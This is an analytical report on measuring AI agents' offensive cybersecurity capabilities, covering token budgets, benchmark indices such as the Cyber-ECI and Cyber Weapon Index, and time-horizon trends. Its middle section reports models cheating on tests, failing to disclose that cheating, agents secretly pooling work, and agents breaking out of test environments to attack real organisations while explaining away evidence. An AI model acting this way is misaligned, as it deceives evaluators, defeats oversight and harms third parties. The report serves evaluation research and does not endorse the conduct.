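AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. The best single run reached step 22, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole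 attack. AISI later revised the 14-hour estimate to 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million, a gain of a little under two steps per doubling. If that trend continued, it would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps. Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed the whole range in some of its runs with 100 million tokens.

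No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions, even from models that can complete it with a larger budget.

The effect also appears on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Costs add up because a reliable score takes many tasks and several runs of each. Running 71 tasks five times each at $10 a run would cost about $3,500 per model.

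Even a budget of 50 million tokens may be too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, tested ten models on a 71-task suite. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do. The evaluators also told the models whether each answer was right, so a model could keep trying until it succeeded. That is fairly realistic for exploit development, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked.

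An evaluator can also spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or on several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five tests outside cybersecurity. On a set of medical questions, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average score from 50% to 78%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. Writing an exploit is probably more like the mathematics test, since both involve long stretches of work in which later steps build on earlier ones.

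When AISI tracks progress over time, it deliberately sets a low budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap the newest models solve nearly everything and it can't measure the differences between them. The cap also means the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that they have no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts. Average progress can make a model look more capable than its completion rate does. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives later results for a 32-step range, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average but finished only one run in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven runs in ten.

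### Two models called Mythos Preview

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. AISI received two checkpoints of Mythos Preview at different times. Its first results, published in April, came from the earlier one. That checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaged 22 steps and could not complete Cooling Tower.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about as good. The Decoder reported AISI's first result for it as 2 completions in 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 in 10. Anyone comparing the two sets of results could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated.

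AISI then tested the newer checkpoint. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI calls this stronger checkpoint the April version and says Project Glasswing members received it on 7 April. Some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were therefore right about the earlier checkpoint, whose scores they had. Others were relying on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

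Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better. If two equally good models completed nine of twenty attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen by chance more than a third of the time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate test of the same kind, also reports high variance between runs. On ExploitBench, the April version beat GPT-5.5 by 18 full exploits to none, which is much stronger evidence for the gap.

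### Safeguards and refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on their public products they also run classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. A refusal normally scores as a failure, so scores with these safeguards on show roughly what an ordinary customer could get from the model. Evaluators switch the safeguards off to measure the most a model can do.

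Models can still refuse tasks when the classifiers are switched off, because safety training also causes refusals. In the Anthropic evaluations described below, the models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training, which could have lowered their scores. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training, but did not use them in these runs. One of the models stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which a simple pass-or-fail test would count as a failure.

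### Cheating and the July 2026 incidents

A model cheats on a test when it earns credit without doing what the test is meant to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, counts this as cheating even if the model breaks no explicit rule. In its old test records, CAISI found models that had looked up answers online and others that had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, NIST lists three cases of GPT-5 solving a task with an answer it found online, and one case of o3, an older OpenAI model, doing the same.

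AISI looked for cheating in its own capture-the-flag tests and published the results in July 2026. The Decoder reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Not every attempt to cheat succeeds, but if a model cheated successfully in 10% of its runs and would otherwise have failed those runs, its score would be 10 points too high. By comparison, the top two models on CyberGym in June were 1.3 points apart.

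Evaluators can't rely on models' own accounts to detect cheating. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models did not reliably report cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a far more serious case on 21 July. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and they were looking for the test's solutions. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

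OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several ways the test had stopped measuring what it was supposed to. Agents, the separate running copies of a model, were meant to work alone but had found a way to exchange messages and pool their work. Their attempts were not independent, so a pass could not show what one agent could do by itself. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer string by cheating, but they kept working because they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether a model used the assigned flaw.

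OpenAI's own version of the grader did not make that check. Without it, GPT-5.5's original ExploitGym score would have been 75% higher. If OpenAI used the same grader for its published ExploitGym scores as for the July runs, those scores are not comparable with the original ones.

The tasks themselves added to the problem. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The other 700 may not all be exploitable either, because they make up 78% of the test and its designers told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the flaws could lead to code execution. Models may have passed some of these tasks by using other flaws or by cheating.

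The break-in was evidence of real ability, even though it made the test results unreliable. The models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks already suggested this level of skill. But the agents pooled their work and used a very large amount of compute, so the incident is a poor guide to what one model can do on an ordinary budget.

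OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described the test environments as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

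Anthropic later revised that view. It found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. One type of automated monitor would have missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

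AISI had an incident of its own in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents trying to solve a cyber range acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor runs as they happen and check that each task can be solved as intended.

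Anthropic's incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, which would barely change an average score, so they matter mainly as failures of containment. Routine cheating distorts scores more, and NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* urges evaluators to search for it.

### What a published score must state

AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, which many still leave out. McFadyen and colleagues add the rules for submitting answers and the feedback that models receive. Given the other problems above, a reader needs to know:

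- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards the evaluator switched off
- the number of attempts at each task, and how the evaluator combined them
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and whether the score was still rising when runs reached them
- whether the model had internet access, and whether it could find out that an answer was wrong and try again
- what the grader accepted as success, how the evaluator looked for cheating, and how it scored the runs where it found any

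## Combining many tests into one index

Even when evaluators publish all of those details, their scores can rarely be used to rank models, because few models have been run on the same tests. Researchers introduce new tests when the old ones become too easy, and hardly anyone runs an old model on a new test where it would score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 general benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

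A joint paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general AI ability. The Cyber-ECI adapts that method to cybersecurity.

### Why a plain average fails

A plain average of the available scores favours models with no scores on the hard tests. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and 17.5% on ExploitGym, for an average of 50.3%. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym, 14 points below Mythos Preview. If an index had no ExploitGym score for GLM-5.1, a plain average would put it 18 points ahead of Mythos Preview.

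Counting missing scores as zero has the opposite fault, since a model would fall in the ranking whenever a new test came out. Comparing models only on tests they have all taken would be fair but leave little to compare. The tests that nearly every model has taken also tend to be old, and the strongest models all score near the maximum on them.

Ho and colleagues take their approach from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together from the scores.

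### Ability, difficulty and slope

The model behind the index is a single formula for the score that a given AI model should get on a given benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, α is the benchmark's slope, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as ability increases. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it flattens out near 0% for much weaker models and near 100% for much stronger ones.

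The slope depends on how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can probably do most of the others, so scores climb steeply as ability rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models with abilities close to 145.4, but worse at separating the rest.

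The formula also works backwards, from a score to an ability. The log-odds of a score *s* is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. In these terms the formula becomes:

log-odds = α(C − D)

A model that has taken two tests can then link models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and model B scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. B's ability is 13.9 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 13.9 points below that of the hard test, so the two difficulties are about 28 points apart. If model A scores 50% on the easy test and model C scores 50% on the hard test, C is about 28 points more able than A, even though their scores are the same. A real fit also has to estimate the slopes, and it uses many such links, so one model's lucky or unlucky score has little effect. Ho and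 colleagues left out models with three or fewer results because they add too little overlap between tests.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 instead. A value of 150 has no meaning by itself, and the scale has no maximum, but differences between models can be compared.

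For simplicity, the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, though Ho and colleagues accept that this is false. The formula still fit fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for about four fifths of the variation on average (mean R² of 0.81). But Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that involved images. Cybersecurity has similar exceptions that a single number for each model can't show. For example, GPT-5.5 exploited more of ExploitGym's kernel flaws than Mythos Preview did.

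### Collecting the scores

Epoch AI lists fifteen tests for the June 2026 version of the Cyber-ECI. This report has already mentioned most of them. The others are CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios from Irregular; a private web-exploit test from the security company XBOW; Microsoft's CTI-REALM; and InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash, which Lyptus Research ran for its work on time horizons.

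| What the model has to do | Tests, with attempts allowed | Who supplied the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit flaws in software | CyberGym, ExploitGym, ExploitBench, CVE-Bench (pass@1); SCONE-bench (pass@8); XBOW's web test (unconfirmed) | Mostly the benchmarks' creators; OpenAI for CVE-Bench; Anthropic for SCONE-bench |
| Retrieve a hidden string | AISI's four difficulty tiers, Cybench (pass@1); OpenAI's set (pass@12); InterCode-CTF | AISI; Cybench's public leaderboard; OpenAI; Lyptus Research |
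| Attack a simulated network | AISI's two ranges, CyScenarioBench (pass@1); OpenAI's 15 ranges (pass@16) | AISI; the models' developers |
| Turn plain instructions into shell commands | NL2Bash | Lyptus Research |
| Write rules that detect attacks in computer logs | CTI-REALM (average reward from 0 to 1) | Mostly the benchmark's creators |

Thirteen of the fifteen entries test attacking, mostly by having a model build exploits or use them to reach some other goal. Only CTI-REALM focuses on defence. The entries barely test discovery. A model has to find the flaw on its own in SCONE-bench and in OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, which provides neither a description nor source code, but it earns credit only if it then exploits the flaw. No entry tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in source code, so a developer could greatly improve its model's ability to find them without raising its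 Cyber-ECI.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the current description of the method, refers to 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. The fifteen entries add up to 34 if each of AISI's four tiers and two ranges, each of OpenAI's 15 ranges, and each of two versions of OpenAI's capture-the-flag set counts as a separate benchmark.

If Epoch AI does count OpenAI's ranges this way, they would make up 15 of the 34 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, because the fit uses one overall score per benchmark rather than results on individual tasks. A pass or fail on one range would therefore count as a full observation, just like a model's result on all 898 ExploitGym tasks. The ranges are also internal to OpenAI, so they would affect the positions of OpenAI's models far more than those of other developers' models.

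The mixture of pass@k rules does less harm than one might expect. If every model gets 16 attempts on a test, all the scores go up, and the fit simply gives the test a lower difficulty. The main cost is at the top, where strong models all pass. Differences between models *within* one test are worse, because the fit can only read them as differences in ability. There are a few of these:

- On AISI's corporate range, Epoch AI used runs with 100 million tokens for every model except GPT-4o, which had 10 million. It judged that GPT-4o had stopped improving well before that limit.
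- On ExploitBench, Epoch AI took the better of each model's coached and uncoached results for each flaw. It worked from the full run data for every model except the April version of Mythos Preview, whose averages it copied from the benchmark's website.
- On SCONE-bench, it gave Mythos Preview 100% because Anthropic had written that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Other models' scores come from a chart of results on the full benchmark, which has 405 contracts. If Anthropic's remark refers to the 12 recent contracts it used in May, the scores are not from the same test.

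Epoch AI also read several sets of scores off published charts, including AISI's, Anthropic's and XBOW's. An error of a point or so is harmless in the middle of the scale but can matter near the top. Some results are missing because nobody published them in a usable form. For example, AISI did not give Mythos Preview's average number of steps on the industrial range, so the index leaves out the model's completed runs there.

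Developers supplied many of the other scores and can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk for the general ECI and offsets it by running models itself and using independent leaderboards, but it ran none of the fifteen cybersecurity tests. Results from AISI and the benchmarks' creators provide some outside evidence, though OpenAI's ranges and capture-the-flag set have no equivalent check.

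### Setting the ceilings

The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Some tests contain tasks that nobody can complete, so Epoch AI divides raw scores on those tests by an estimate of the highest possible score. That estimate is 65% for ExploitGym, the middle of its designers' range of 60–70%. It is 95% for CyberGym, because Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw.

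Suppose a model has a raw score of 30% on a test with a ceiling of 65%. Its adjusted score is 30/65, or 46%, and its log-odds rise from −0.85 to −0.15. On a test with a slope of 0.1, that rise equals about 7 index points. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the general ECI at about 8 points.

In practice the effect on the ranking can be much smaller, because a ceiling raises every model's adjusted score on the test and the fit then lowers the test's difficulty. The ranking depends on the gap between models, which the table shows in log-odds on ExploitGym for two pairs of models under three possible ceilings. The first pair uses the original results from May 2026, and the second the scores that OpenAI published in September.

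| Assumed ceiling | Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 (17.5% and 13.4%) | GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 (42.4% and 30.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 1.28 |

In June, Epoch AI could fairly say that its results were not sensitive to any ceiling of 50% or more. The right-hand column suggests that this no longer holds, since the choice between 65% and 50% now changes the gap by more than two thirds. The uncertainty about the ceiling matters now because the models have improved, not because anyone made a new mistake.

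With a ceiling, the log-odds become the logarithm of the ratio between the raw score and its distance from the ceiling. When that distance is short, as it already is on CyberGym, a small error in the score or the ceiling changes the ratio a lot. Mythos Preview's 83.1% and GPT-5.5's 81.8% are 0.12 apart in log-odds with a ceiling of 95%, but would be 0.54 apart with a ceiling of 85%. Epoch AI suspects that 95% is too high. CyberGym's prompt does not make it very clear that a model must use the assigned flaw, and Anthropic reports that leading models cause some crash on at least 95% of the tasks if any flaw counts. Some of the failures may therefore come from the prompt's wording.

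A ceiling also has to be known, at least roughly, before a test can go into the index. Epoch AI left out Anthropic's own exploit-development results partly because it could not work out the best achievable score. (They had also come out only shortly before its article.)

### Fitting the scores and fixing the scale

The general ECI uses almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI has to place them on the ECI's scale before it can calculate a Cyber-ECI. Epoch AI says it first fits the general and cybersecurity benchmarks together, using models with scores on both kinds to link the two sets. It then holds every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and estimates each model's ability again, using only its cybersecurity scores.

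In the second stage it looks for the abilities that minimise this total:

sum of (expected score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × sum of C²

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. Epoch AI's full equation also adds the squares of the slopes and difficulties, but these are constant at this stage. The last term is a small penalty on large abilities, which Epoch AI includes to make fitting more efficient. The penalty also keeps the ability estimate finite for a model that scores 100% on everything. Without it, the fit would keep improving as that model's ability rose towards infinity.

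The fit minimizes squared errors in the scores, which limits how much errors near a test's ceiling affect the index. If a test with a slope of 0.1 is the only evidence about a model, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 index points, while a rise from 97% to 98% adds about 4. But if the model also scores 50% on a second test with the same slope, and the two results originally implied the same ability, the rise from 97% to 98% adds only about 0.05 points. The estimate barely moves because even a small change in ability would noticeably worsen the fit to the 50% score.

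A near-ceiling score is therefore a problem mainly when a model has few scores in the middle of the range, so Epoch AI gives a model a Cyber-ECI only if it has at least two cybersecurity scores between 5% and 95%, after adjusting for ceilings.

Tests that are too hard cause a related problem. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero, because all the data come from the flat bottom of the curve. CyScenarioBench was such a benchmark for a while. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on it, and Mythos Preview reached 29.2%. If the fit sets a test's difficulty too high, the index may overstate the ability of the first model to do well on it, until more models have scores in the middle.

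Epoch AI reports the Cyber-ECI on the same scale as the general ECI, so a model with a Cyber-ECI of 160 does as well on cybersecurity tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. However, the method forces the two indices to rise at the same overall pace. Readers can use the Cyber-ECI to look for a sudden jump by one model, but not to tell whether AI is improving faster at cybersecurity than at other things.

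The general ECI now uses a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope at once. The Cyber-ECI still uses the older least-squares fit described here, so its values may lag behind updates to the general index.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on randomly redrawn versions of the data. The joint fit provides 200 redrawn sets of difficulties and slopes. For each set, Epoch AI resamples every model's cybersecurity scores ten times with replacement, so some scores repeat and others are left out. It recalculates the models' abilities for all 2,000 samples and publishes the middle 90% of the results as the interval.

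The interval is wide when a model's tests imply different abilities, but it can be too narrow when the model has few scores. Two tests can easily agree by luck, and if both imply an ability of 155, every redrawn sample will give the same estimate, apart from the uncertainty in the tests themselves.

Redrawing the scores also can't reveal an error that is in all of them. If the ceiling for ExploitGym is wrong, it is wrong in all 2,000 samples. Undetected cheating, developers' unpublished results, and the choice of the fifteen tests also affect every sample. The published interval must therefore understate the true uncertainty about a model's ability to exploit software, though nobody has measured by how much.

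### Which tests put Mythos Preview ahead

In June the index placed Mythos Preview well above earlier models. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Cybench and CyberGym contributed little to the lead because Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on both.

A good part of the index gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 probably comes from ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws. In the first published scores, using Epoch AI's ceilings, Mythos Preview led by 1.13 in log-odds on ExploitBench, 0.35 on ExploitGym and 0.12 on CyberGym. This comparison is rough, because each lead must be divided by its test's slope to become index points.

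The four tests also differ in how independent they are. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and SCONE-bench, and accounts conflict over who ran it on ExploitBench. AISI ran its own ranges, so its results are the best outside support for the jump. They also show an improvement, which the index understates because it leaves out the completed runs on the industrial range. On this evidence, the claim that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software than earlier models looks solid, but the exact size of the jump in index points is much less certain.

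### A simpler index: the Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a US government contractor, avoided the problem of missing scores by running every model on the same tests itself. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published in September, introduced the Cyber Weapon Index with results for 18 American and Chinese models. The index is the plain average of two scores out of 100:

Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research + attack progress) / 2

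For the vulnerability-research score, models look for flaws in two compiled programs without seeing the source code. One is a small program with a planted flaw. The other is a large software library of a widely used type, with a real, previously unseen flaw. For the attack-progress score, models try to take over a corporate Windows network, once starting with a stolen login and once without. They earn points for how far they get through seven stages, from gathering information to full administrator control. Booz Allen uses network and security logs to score them, instead of the models' own accounts.

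This index gives discovery half of the total weight, while the Cyber-ECI gives it almost none, so the two could rank the same models differently even if neither contains an error.

| Model | Vulnerability research | Attack progress | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines | 38 |
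| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Full control | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Obtaining logins | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Getting in | 13 |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 have quite different skills, and they tie at 38 only because the index weights its two halves equally. If vulnerability research made up three quarters of the index, Kimi K3 would lead by 38 to 29. If it made up one quarter, Muse Spark would lead by 47 to 38. Booz Allen does not argue for equal weights, and it is hard to see what the argument would be. It does publish the scores for both halves, so readers can apply their own weights.

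The column for the furthest stage can also mislead. GLM-5.2 reached full control and Claude Opus 4.8 did not, yet Opus 4.8 has the higher attack-progress score. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a security practitioner's review, Sanabria (2026) was puzzled that several models appeared to have reached the objective when the text described only one or two as having done so. He worked out that the others had reached it only occasionally, and that full marks seem to require reaching it reliably.

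The vulnerability-research half of the index uses only two programs, and Booz Allen's account of the results is confusing. Booz Allen reports that American, Chinese, open and closed models all scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability-research score of 0. Perhaps the remark covers only some of the models, or the planted flaw counts for little in the score. Booz Allen also writes that all nine of the leading models it tested through their developers' services scored zero on the real flaw, but also that Anthropic's best models identified it and Mythos exploited it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the report never reconciles these statements. Mythos's score of 74 may well reflect a real advantage, but one flaw in one library is weak evidence for it.

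Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, so that differences in score would come from the models alone, but an attacker would have no reason to go without it. When Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, a program that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, the model's performance rivalled that of Mythos. The Next Web identifies the model as Sonnet 5 and says the harness closed a 67-point gap, though Booz Allen gives no index score for the combination. The Cyber-ECI's scores come from evaluators who used different supporting software, and any resulting difference in score counts as a difference in ability.

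Sanabria also points out that Booz Allen does not report what the attacks cost, and that even a five-figure sum might deter criminals. He assumes that the test network had no active defenses. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and had intrusion sensors running, but mentions using them only to verify results. As The Next Web notes, the company launched the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it benefits commercially if readers find the scores alarming.

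By late October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models and ranked Claude Opus 5 first, after it gained full control of the network in every attempt, with or without a stolen login. Two other new entrants, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to carry out attacks, though they might have complied if Booz Allen had had special access. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk. They can still earn points for vulnerability research, but their rank partly depends on what kind of account the tester had.

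## Reading the trend: months ahead, doubling times and the open-weight gap

Points on an index like the Cyber-ECI have no natural meaning, so analysts often convert the differences between models into time. They call a model seven months ahead of trend, say that ability doubles every five months, or estimate how long the best downloadable models take to catch up with the best closed ones. These figures are easy to grasp, but they can change a lot with the choice of tests, the token budget and the trend line's start date.

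### How far ahead of trend was Mythos Preview?

To calculate a lead in months, an analyst plots the leading models' scores against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line gives an expected score for any date, and its slope is the number of points gained per month:

months ahead = (model's score − score expected on its release date) / points gained per month

Suppose the trend line rises by 1.5 points a month and predicts a score of 150 for April 2026. A model released that month with a score of 160.5 is 10.5 points above the line, or 7 months ahead. On the old trend, leading models would have reached that score in November 2026.

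In June 2026 Epoch AI compared models with the linear trend in Cyber-ECI scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was very probably above the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The two intervals overlap, but this is weak evidence that the models were equally far ahead, because an error in the trend line would shift both in the same direction.

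The start date matters because progress seems to have sped up around the end of 2024. A line that begins earlier would be flatter and predict a lower score for April 2026, and both changes would make a new model look further ahead. In the example, a line that rises by 1.2 points a month and predicts 148.5 would put the same model 10 months ahead instead of 7. Epoch AI's choice of early 2025 therefore gives a more cautious estimate of the lead than an earlier start would.

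The choice of models matters at least as much. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5, so using it in place of the April version would have cut the lead from 7 months to something like 3. Including the new models when fitting the line also makes them look less exceptional, because their scores raise the line.

Few people have run models from early 2025 on ExploitBench or ExploitGym, so Mythos Preview's distance above the trend line depends on the few models with scores on both these tests and older ones.

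CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides an outside check because CAISI ran both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 itself. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 led on a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had described a similar pattern in AISI's results in May. An index made only of capture-the-flag tasks would have put GPT-5.5 in front, so the "7 months ahead" figure mostly reflects exploit development.

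Later releases help show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off. It was 7 months ahead of the old trend in April, so that trend would have reached the same level in November. OpenAI was already running GPT-5.6 Sol by July, and in OpenAI's September table that model scored well above Mythos Preview's original results on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Scoring differences may explain part of the difference in results. Even so, a second developer seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level about four months before the old trend would have, which suggests that the trend had become steeper.

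### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work. METR, a research non-profit, popularised the method for software engineering. Evaluators time experts on a set of tasks, or ask experts to estimate the times, and then run a model on the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The curve has the same S shape as the one behind the Cyber-ECI, but it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the scores, so the result is in hours rather than arbitrary points.

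Some evaluators use the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites METR's results for Kimi K2, an older Moonshot AI model whose horizon was 58 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. If β is about the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate, so doubling times are easier to compare across studies than the horizons themselves.

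*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), a self-described rough research note, applied METR's method to five cybersecurity benchmarks, with tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every 5 months. The expert times were estimates, and each model had only one attempt per task.

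Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later did a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period but every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.3 in a year, and the faster rate by about 4.3.

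The token budget had an even larger effect. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, a 3.4-fold increase. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about 10 months of progress, more than Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's whole lead. Some of the gain may come from second attempts rather than the extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, says Lyptus Research gave the larger budget only to tasks that the model had failed. The model would probably have solved some of those on a second attempt even without more tokens.

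In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. The change raises the implied growth in a year from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

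When AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure leaving out one model at a time, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement makes a doubling time of about 4 to 6 months fairly convincing for the period before Mythos Preview. But it is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be, because the studies use much the same method and many of the same models.

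Human completion times are a common weakness in these estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few timed results for those. If every task took experts twice as long as recorded, all the time horizons would double but the doubling time would stay the same. If the estimates are too low only for the long tasks, recent progress is faster than it looks.

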